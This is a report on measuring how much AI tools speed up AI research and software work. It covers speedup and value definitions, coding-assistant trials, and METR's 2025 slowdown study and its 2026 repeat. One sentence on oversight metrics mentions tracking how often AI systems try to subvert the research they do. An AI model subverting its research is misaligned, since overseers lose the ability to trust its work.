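# How much AI systems speed up AI research and development today

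## What counts as speeding up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI models, including choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models. AI companies and academic groups now use AI systems for parts of this work. Estimates of the effect on their speed range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, and much of the variation comes from people using "speed" to describe different measurements.

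Definitions of AI research and development vary. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design of better chips when it serves that purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. The choice of definition affects the size of the speedup, because AI can speed up some of these activities much more than others. Toner and colleagues point out that research at a company also depends on raising money, hiring people and buying computers, and a coding assistant (any AI tool that helps write software) does little to make a shipment of chips arrive sooner.

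Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, dividing the work at a leading AI company into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, splits these phases into over sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. For example, a team might suspect that a cleaner set of maths problems would improve its next model. It *decides* that the idea deserves computing time ahead of rival ideas, then *designs* an experiment, such as training two small models that differ only in the problems they train on. It *builds* the experiment, mostly by writing and debugging code, and *runs* the training jobs overnight while an engineer watches for crashes and restarts whatever fails. The team then *analyzes* the scores to see whether the difference is bigger than chance would explain,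 and *communicates* the result in a memo to the people who will train the large model.

The phases of AI research take very different amounts of time. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI for an earlier project described hypotheses as quick to form and implementation as slow, and both as crucial. A tool that only writes code can therefore save many hours, but it doesn't shorten the overnight wait for training jobs.

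AI coding tools have changed a lot in five years. In 2021, coding assistants were autocomplete tools. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview that year, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and through 2023 people asked chatbots for snippets of code and copied them into their editors. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run code and work through multi-step tasks with little intervention, arrived in 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview that February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by mid-2026, agents at the company were delegating hours of work to other agents, so one person could run many in parallel. Results from a 2022 study of coding assistants apply to autocomplete and carry over poorly to agents that work unattended for hours.

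### Four quantities

The simplest thing to measure is the speedup on a task, which is the time the task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If AI cuts a task from six hours to three, the speedup is 2x, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. When someone uses AI, nobody can observe how long that person would have taken to do the same task to the same standard without it. A randomized trial assigns AI to tasks or people by chance and estimates the missing time from comparable tasks, whereas survey respondents have to guess it.

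Many studies report a change in time instead of a speedup. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time. Tasks that take 19% more time are done at 1/1.19, or about 0.84x, the original speed, and tasks that take 18% less time are done at 1/0.82, or about 1.22x. Speedups grow faster than time savings, so 50% less time is a 2x speedup and 90% less is 10x.

Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work over a week or month is with AI than it would be without it. The comparison is with the work they would have chosen in a world without AI, which may be very different from the work they did.

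Researcher uplift is a narrower measure of how many times more research a researcher gets done in a given time with AI than the same researcher would without it, using the same computing power. Kwa (2026), writing for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do), uses the term for the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises. Computing power is held fixed because a researcher with twice as many chips can run more experiments, whether or not AI wrote the code.

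The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities or algorithms improve overall than they would without AI help. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of very rapid AI development, defines it by comparing algorithmic progress made with AI to algorithmic progress made by humans alone. For a forecasting exercise, METR (2025) instead defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms), but still saw signs that some forecasters had interpreted the question differently. The counterfactual is a whole company, or the whole field, working without AI but with the same people and computers, and no one can run that experiment.

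A progress multiplier is normally smaller than the researcher uplift that produces it, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour. Kwa borrows an estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x.

METR's inspection of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, reported two of these quantities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, while staff who used the most capable internal model estimated their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person is different from an acceleration of the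 whole company.

Even the 1.9x figure is not quite a progress multiplier, because it compares Anthropic with its own recent past, when staff already had chatbots and early agents. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

### Speed and value

Suppose a researcher works 36 hours of a 40-hour week as she did before AI. She spends the other 4 hours with an AI agent, building an interactive dashboard for her data that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 36 + 40 = 76 hours, so the speedup is 76/40 = 1.9x for the week and 10x for the dashboard alone. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as 4 hours of her ordinary work, the week's output is worth 36 + 4 = 40 hours of ordinary work. She would have produced the same value without AI, so her value uplift is 1.0x.

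It is hard to say what a dashboard is worth, but her choices put limits on it. She didn't build one when it would have taken 40 hours but did when it took 4, so it is presumably worth at least 4 hours of her time and less than 40. Her value uplift is therefore between 1.0x and 1.9x, and timing the week's tasks always gives the top of that range.

METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, gives the general version. Call the tasks a person would do in a typical day without AI the old tasks, and the tasks they do once AI is available the new tasks. Then, under some simplifying assumptions:

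uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

Timing the tasks researchers did before AI underestimates the speedup because it leaves out what they gain by shifting their hours to tasks AI has made faster. Timing the tasks they do now overestimates it, because the comparison assumes that someone without AI would do tasks they would never have taken on. Price indices have the same two biases, because shoppers buy more of what has become cheaper.

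METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed sets of code changes that are reviewed before they join a project). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She keeps the even split and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 1.33x. The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours, a speedup of 1.5x. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, her value uplift is about 1.41x. The three measures differ more when AI saves more time. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speedup is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new tasks, and the value uplift is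 2.24x.

Agents make this worse because they can reduce the effort some projects take to almost nothing. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone takes on only because AI has made it take so little effort. In an update on its repeat trial of coding assistants, METR (2026) reports that some developers said they now attempted different types of tasks that relied on AI's strengths, which gave METR a reason to worry about such shifts. Differences in time between the two arms of the trial might then not match differences in value.

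METR (2026) had similar problems when it used a language model to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding sessions. One was the same shift towards nice-to-have tools. The transcripts also left out every task for which people didn't use AI. And the model estimated how long an "experienced software engineer" would need, but people mostly do work they specialise in, so they would probably have been quicker than that without AI.

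Technical workers report this kind of gap. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 of them, the median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected a larger gap because of cases like an academic who spends 4 hours of a working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The other 90% of the week is unchanged, so the speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, though the website may matter very little.

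An estimate that starts from a list of old tasks can still be too high. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that use of the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They combined the wage-weighted share of work in which people regularly use Claude (about 11%) with an 80% cut in the time each task takes. METR thinks the figure is more likely too high than too low, even though a list of tasks from before AI should make it a lower bound. The 80% comes from particular requests, such as translating one paragraph, but the estimate applies it to a whole category of work, such as everything a translator reads and rewrites. If people bring Claude the requests it handles best, they will save a lot of time on those requests while the rest of the category goes no faster.

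The inequalities depend on the assumption that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. This assumption could fail for many reasons. For example, Kwa mentions that writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be. If the researcher built her dashboard because she enjoyed it and nobody opens it, her week is worth 36 hours of ordinary work, and her value uplift is 0.9x.

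A task that AI makes possible can also be very valuable. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic had evidently not been willing to spend that much of anyone's time on it, so the result was worth less than four years of work, but surely more than the few hours an engineer spent supervising.

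### Kinds of evidence

Because no single number captures all this, Chan and colleagues propose that companies and outside groups track fourteen metrics together. Most existing data comes from benchmarks, standard tests of what AI models can do, which they think may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. Their metrics come from experiments, staff surveys, operational records and facts about the organisation such as headcount. Several bear directly on speed:

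- trials that compare humans alone, AI alone and the two together on research tasks;
- the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score;
- researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, task by task;
- software that logs how researchers divide their hours;
- the share of R&D spending that goes to computing.

Each measure has a flaw that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a fall in the computing power needed for a given score could come from better data or larger training runs as easily as from AI help. Time logs can change when a company shifts its priorities, and they give little information about the quality of the work.

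Many of the other metrics concern oversight, such as how often AI-written work contains defects and how often AI systems try to subvert the research they are doing. The metrics that track automation mostly measure how much of the work AI does, and a company can give AI a lot of work without doing research much faster. Anthropic found that as its staff produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

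A controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would settle more questions than most of the existing evidence. METR considers such an experiment extremely informative but hard to organise, The Decoder reports. For now, there are several kinds of evidence, each of which measures some of the four quantities more directly than others.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
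|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Speedup on a task | Expensive, and people who rely on AI may refuse to work without it |
| Usage logs and code repositories | Amount of AI use and code output | Users differ from non-users, and more code need not mean more value |
| Surveys | Perceived speedup or value uplift | People guess badly at how they would work without AI |
| Studies of papers and peer reviews | Traces of AI in research writing | Writing is a small part of research |
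| Company records and staff polls | Code per engineer, perceived researcher uplift | The company chooses what to publish |
| Tests of AI agents on research tasks | What AI can do by itself | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Economic models | Researcher uplift or progress multiplier implied by other data | Results depend on assumptions that are hard to check |
| Capability trends | Pace of progress from all causes together | AI help is hard to separate from computing power and staff |
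| Outside inspection of a company | Progress multiplier at that company | Readers cannot see the confidential evidence |
| Expert judgement | Progress multiplier | Experts may have different quantities in mind |

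## Randomized trials of coding assistants, 2022 to 2026

Programmers who use AI heavily may be more enthusiastic than those who don't, or have jobs that suit the tool, and either could change their output even without AI. This bias, caused by differences between the people or tasks being compared, is called a selection effect. A randomized trial avoids it by assigning AI use at random. If the groups are large, they will be about equally skilled and busy, so a difference in speed too big for chance to explain must come from the AI.

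Researchers can randomize either people or tasks. When they randomize people, each participant works with AI or without it for the whole trial. Such a trial can run for months, long enough to show changes in how people organise their weeks. But programmers' speeds vary so much that detecting a 20% effect takes many participants. In a Google trial where everyone did the same task, times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes.

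When researchers randomize tasks, each participant does some tasks one way and some the other. This compares people with themselves, so a few dozen participants or fewer can be enough. METR took this approach in its trials of open-source developers. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a similar study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI, in which 20 Copilot users worked with both Copilot and an agent, and the researchers randomized the order and the type of task. The drawbacks are that the result depends on which tasks go into the trial, and that habits carry over from one task to the next. For example, someone who has just watched an AI solve a problem may solve the next one faster by hand.

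### Timed tasks

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* and asked them to write a toy web server as quickly as possible. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. The other 50 could use web search and anything else they normally used. The program had to read a request as text and return the right reply, without handling real network traffic. It was finished when it passed twelve automatic tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

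The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the control group's 161. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. A 55.8% reduction in time is a speedup of 2.26x, though people often report it as "56% faster".

These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the control group. Randomization doesn't guarantee that the finishers in the two groups were alike. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make the averages understate how much the tool helped. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

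A toy web server suits autocomplete very well, because so much public code does the same thing. Yet *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, identifies the trial's result as the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) even uses it as a rough guide to how much AI agents might speed up research, while acknowledging that the trial didn't measure research. Other early experiments gave results of similar size. The consulting firm McKinsey had more than forty of its developers work both with and without AI and found comparable savings, according to *Vibe Coding*. *Dear Diary* (2024) reports that programmers at ANZ Bank who had Copilot spent less time on set tasks, with an average productivity gain of 42%.

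*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial, at Google, with a harder task. Google recruited 96 of its engineers in the summer of 2024 and gave half of them three AI features: code completion, a tool that adjusts pasted code to fit its surroundings, and one that edits code on request. Each engineer started with ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that logs messages, update the tests and get every test to pass.

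The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. The headline figure of 21% comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people and adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI. The adjustment mattered because random assignment had produced uneven groups, as it often will with only 48 people in each. In the AI group, 44% of engineers coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and people who coded that much were faster at the task anyway. When Paradis and colleagues adjusted only for familiarity with the programming language and the subject, they estimated a 26% reduction.

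The interval around the 21% runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial is compatible with a large effect or none. Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is much lower than the Upwork estimate mainly because full-time Google engineers differ from freelancers. Their task was also much less like a textbook exercise.

### Field experiments at three companies

Between 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomized developers' access to Copilot during their ordinary work, to help decide how widely to adopt it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the data, which cover 4,867 developers. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

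Microsoft's trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 people, about half of whom received an email offering them Copilot. Only 8.5% of those signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early in April because people in the control group were asking for access. Accenture's trial ran from July to December 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia, and over 60% of those offered Copilot took it up. At the manufacturer, all 3,054 developers got access within about two months, and only the order of the teams was random.

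Because so many people ignored the offer, a simple comparison between the groups would understate how much the tool helped its users. Cui and colleagues correct for this by scaling up the difference. Suppose the offer raises a group's average output by 4%, and 40% of the group start using the tool because of it. If the offer doesn't affect the output of the other 60%, the tool must have raised the new users' output by 10% on average. The result applies to people who would try Copilot because of an email, and they may gain more or less from it than everyone else.

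The estimated rise in pull requests was 27% at Microsoft (standard error 13 percentage points), 18% at Accenture (19) and 54% at the manufacturer (43). The combined estimate is 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. More precise estimates get more weight, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of the combined estimate. The manufacturer had by far the most developers but accounts for only about 6%, because its groups differed in access to the assistant only briefly.

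Accenture had also started another trial but abandoned it when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The remaining data gave a rough estimate of a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

The same data show roughly how much randomization matters. Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the random offers, by comparing how developers' output changed after they adopted Copilot with how everyone else's changed. This method gave gains of 53% at Accenture and 8% at Microsoft, while the randomized estimates were 18% and 27%. Chance could explain some of the difference. Still, an analyst with only the usage records would have thought that Accenture gained far more than Microsoft, while the randomized estimates are weak evidence of the opposite.

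### Pull requests and productivity

A 26% rise in pull requests is a 26% rise in work only if the pull requests stay the same size. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep their scope fairly stable, but an assistant could change those habits. If developers split their work into pieces 20% smaller, 26% more pull requests would contain about as much work as before (1.26 × 0.8 = 1.01). Commits, the smaller changes that developers save along the way, rose by only 14%, so each pull request may have contained fewer of them, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), an observational study of Microsoft engineers, includes separate checks for smaller pull requests and for a shift towards easier work, either of which could raise the count.

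Developers could also be producing worse code. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% after developers adopted Copilot, and no measure of quality got clearly worse. At Accenture, developers compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and compiling the code to find out whether it worked.

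*Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI takes other developers longer to change later. The two-phase experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application with or without an AI assistant, and those with AI took about 31% less time at the median. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned code from the first phase and extended it without AI. There was no significant difference between extending code written with AI and code written without it. This suggests that using AI doesn't make code take much longer to change later, at least for small programs.

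Even if pull requests kept their size and quality, the 26% increase would not measure how much faster developers completed a task, because a weekly count also depends on the time they spend in meetings, reading code and waiting for reviews. The two results could both be right, since the 2.26x speedup from the web server trial would produce 26% more pull requests if it applied to 37% of the time that goes into each one. I would conclude only that Copilot probably increased the amount of coding work developers finished, and nobody measured what the extra work was worth.

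### Chat assistants and agents

Later trials used tools that can write whole programs on request. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 engineers, most of them junior, to build two features with Trio, a Python library new to them. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner (roughly 23 minutes instead of 25, by Anthropic's figures), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand.

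The assistant saved only two minutes, although it could do the whole task. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) attributes this partly to time spent talking to the assistant, since several participants took up to 11 minutes to write their queries. The four people who left everything to the AI were the fastest. Participants also knew a quiz was coming, which gave them a reason to study code they might otherwise have pasted in and forgotten.

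*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a larger time saving in a comparison of 55 students. On one task, students with ChatGPT took 5.9 minutes on average, and students without it took 11.4. The ChatGPT group also scored higher on the coding assessment, 89% to 69%. But only 48% of that group could accurately recall a line of their own code afterwards, compared with 85% of the students who worked without AI.

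There is less evidence on agents, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the results of the few existing studies as mixed. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One tool was an agent that edited their files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines.

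Students with the agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner, but then did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When all the students had to extend their games using only the restricted chatbot, those who had started with the agent did not do much better than the rest, even though they had better code to build on.

Both groups had AI, so this trial cannot measure the speedup over working without it. Balepur and colleagues chose the chatbot as the comparison partly because people in such studies often use AI even when they have agreed not to. Microsoft had already lost its control group in 2023 because Copilot was so popular.

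### Why the results do not form a trend

| Trial | Tool | Participants | Outcome | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | 95 freelancers | Time to write a toy web server | 2.26x speedup (1.3x to 9x) |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers | Pull requests per week | 1.26 times as many (1.06 to 1.46) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Completion and editing features, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | Time to add a logging service | 1.27x speedup (0.97x to 1.67x) |
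| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant | 52 mostly junior engineers | Time to build two features with a new library | About 1.1x speedup, not significant |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent or restricted chatbot | 54 students | Share of requirements met | Higher with the agent; no group without AI |

The trials differed in their tasks and participants as well as their tools. Freelancers wrote a standard program from scratch, Google engineers worked inside a large company's systems, and the engineers using Trio were learning something new. The measured speedup shrank as the tools improved, and METR's 2025 trial seems to continue this pattern, because experienced developers using the AI code editor Cursor took longer with AI than without it. But a better tool can show a smaller effect if the task suits it less.

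The trials also measure different outcomes, and a count of pull requests or a score for meeting requirements is not a substitute for completion time. The intervals are so wide that a true speedup of 1.4x would fit all three trials that have them. To isolate the effect of better tools, researchers would need to give similar people the same tasks with each generation of tool. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compare autocomplete with interactive and autonomous agents, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, but the developers were not randomly assigned to tools.

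The trials' larger limitation as evidence about AI research is their choice of tasks. No randomized trial seems to have measured how much AI speeds up machine learning work, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* lists controlled evaluation of AI-assisted research as work still to do. Participants in the timed trials got a clear description of what their program had to do, and those at Google and on Upwork also had automatic tests that showed when it was finished. Machine learning researchers often lack both. Their training code can run without errors and still produce a worse model, and they may find out only after a long training run.

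## METR's trial that found a slowdown, and its repeat

The trials described so far timed people on set tasks or counted pull requests. In 2025 METR ran a trial that timed experienced open-source developers on their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, even though they believed it had saved them time. Results from a repeat that began in August 2025 point to a small speedup, but METR considers the figures unreliable because so many developers avoided working without AI.

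### How the first trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers through its own contacts and by approaching active contributors to popular software projects on GitHub. Most had been software engineers for over a decade. They had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Every task followed roughly the same procedure:

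1. The developer described a real piece of work that the project needed, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted a pull request.
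5. Another developer typically reviewed the code. The participant made any changes the reviewer wanted, then reported the time spent before and after the review.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. They had described each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't look more productive just by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, as developers could in the field experiments.

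When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. METR gave most of them some basic training and a subscription to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent. Developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models. When the coin flip ruled AI out, they could still use search engines but no generative AI, including autocomplete.

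The trial measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI. METR examined a sample of the screen recordings and found that developers never prompted a model in about one in six AI-allowed tasks, and used AI anyway in 3 of 54 AI-disallowed tasks. Both behaviors make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they would make the measured effect smaller rather than create one.

### How METR estimated the effect

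As in the Google trial, the estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time. Becker and colleagues adjusted it for how hard each task had looked beforehand:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and δ reflects how closely actual times follow the forecasts. β is the average difference in the logarithm of the time between tasks with AI allowed and tasks without, given the same forecast. Raising *e* to the power of β turns this into a ratio of times, so a β of about 0.174 gives 1.19, or 19% more time with AI allowed. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome cannot have influenced the forecasts.

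The adjustment considerably reduced the estimated slowdown. Before it, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Several other ways of estimating the effect also showed a slowdown.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when developers can use AI | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
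| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecasts before each task | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result (95% interval) | 19% more (2% to 39% more) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers' final estimate implies that it would take 48 minutes with AI, while the measured result implies about 71 minutes.

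The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so their mistake was specifically about how much AI would help. The outside experts misjudged AI's effect even more, although they had detailed information about the trial and stood to earn $50 or more for an accurate answer. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial doesn't fully explain why the developers misjudged the effect. But their error is a reason to be cautious about every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

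### Why AI might have slowed them down

METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and used 84 of those hours to compare how developers spent their time with and without AI. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and they were idle a little more often.

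The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting. If they had done neither, a task would still have taken roughly 4% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.87 = 1.035), so they must have lost time in other ways too.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, so they present this analysis as only suggestive.

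One of the five explanations for the slowdown is that developers were too optimistic about AI. They were free to ignore it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Their optimism explains why the slowdown lasted, but something else must have caused it.

The developers also knew their code extremely well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. It could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

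The size of the projects probably also contributed to the slowdown. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated repositories, sometimes making unrelated changes that they had to find and undo. The AI also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge, for example that one odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it.

Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and doing it by hand. METR had preliminary evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out tests and documentation or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer would have to fix these problems before merging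 the code.

One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, a JavaScript program that reproduces much of a web browser. He did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. One of those nine, a performance problem he expected to solve in 30 minutes, took him over four hours. When he used Cursor's agent to write tests, it kept departing from the style of the existing ones, so he had to check its work and refine his prompt repeatedly. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go badly wrong until he restarted the session. He found repetitive work more fun this way, because getting the agent to do everything became a game, but he didn't think it was faster. Without AI, he just sat down and wrote code he already understood.

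Other participants may have made a similar trade. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study ended, possibly for benefits other than speed.

### Objections to the result

Sixteen developers is a small sample, but METR randomized 246 tasks rather than people. Becker and colleagues got a similar interval when they allowed for similarities among one developer's tasks, and a somewhat wider one with a method that also resampled the developers. The main interval starts at 2% more time, so a slightly wider one could include no effect.

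The small number of developers matters more for predicting how AI would affect other people. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyses the data on the assumption that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials with the same AI could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The paper puts the probability that the average effect is a slowdown at 66% to 79%. That is reasonable evidence of a slowdown, but much weaker than the headline suggests when applied beyond these developers.

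Inexperience is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer did also made little difference. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to this kind of agent, thought METR's training and a little reading were enough to learn to use it.

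Very experienced users at first seemed to be an exception to the slowdown. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of practice with Cursor took about 25% less time with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including his tasks changes the estimate for experienced users to roughly no effect. These results no longer provide evidence that long practice helps, though two developers are too few to settle the question.

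The objection that the projects were unusual is largely right, and Becker and colleagues raise it themselves. Their explanations imply that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. In AI research, the result may therefore apply better to an engineer who maintains a company's large, old training system than to a researcher who writes a short script for one experiment.

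Developers recorded their own time and sometimes had several tasks in progress, so overlapping work could have distorted the measured times. If someone answered email while the AI was generating code, the recorded time would overstate how much AI slowed them down. But waiting took up only about 4% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, so excluding it would not turn the slowdown into a speedup. METR also timed the same tasks both ways and found a 25% slowdown using screen recordings and 24% using self-reported times. The trial could not measure the effect of running several agents at once, since hardly anyone worked that way in early 2025.

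Developers could have taken longer with AI because they did more on each task. They did write more code per task when they had AI, though this difference could be due to chance. But the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. Developers could also have abandoned inconvenient tasks after seeing the coin flip, but METR still found a 21% slowdown among those who had finished everything they had committed to.

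### The repeat

By August 2025 many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR started the repeat that month to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR now paid developers $50 an hour, but the design was otherwise much the same.

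METR published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which also explains why METR didn't trust them. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, which is a speedup of 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x). New developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), a speedup of 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x). Both intervals include zero change.

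METR wrote the first of these results as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time, and people have misread it in opposite ways. *Vibe Coding* describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged from the original slowdown, apparently because it overlooks the change of sign. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that claimed METR had shown an 18% productivity boost.

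The change from 19% more time to 18% less is about 2.3 standard errors, according to a rough calculation from the published intervals that treats the two estimates as independent. Chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. But the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who did not, and the tools, pay and tasks had all changed since the first trial.

The gap between returning and new developers is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, and it is reasonable to pool the two groups. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled them using the public data and estimated that allowing AI reduced the time per task by 6%, a speedup of about 1.06x.

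### Selection effects in the repeat

METR (2026) calls the data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. The main reason is that the developers who expected AI to help them most were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join because they would have had to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without AI. If these developers gained more from AI than the others, their absence makes the estimated speedup too small.

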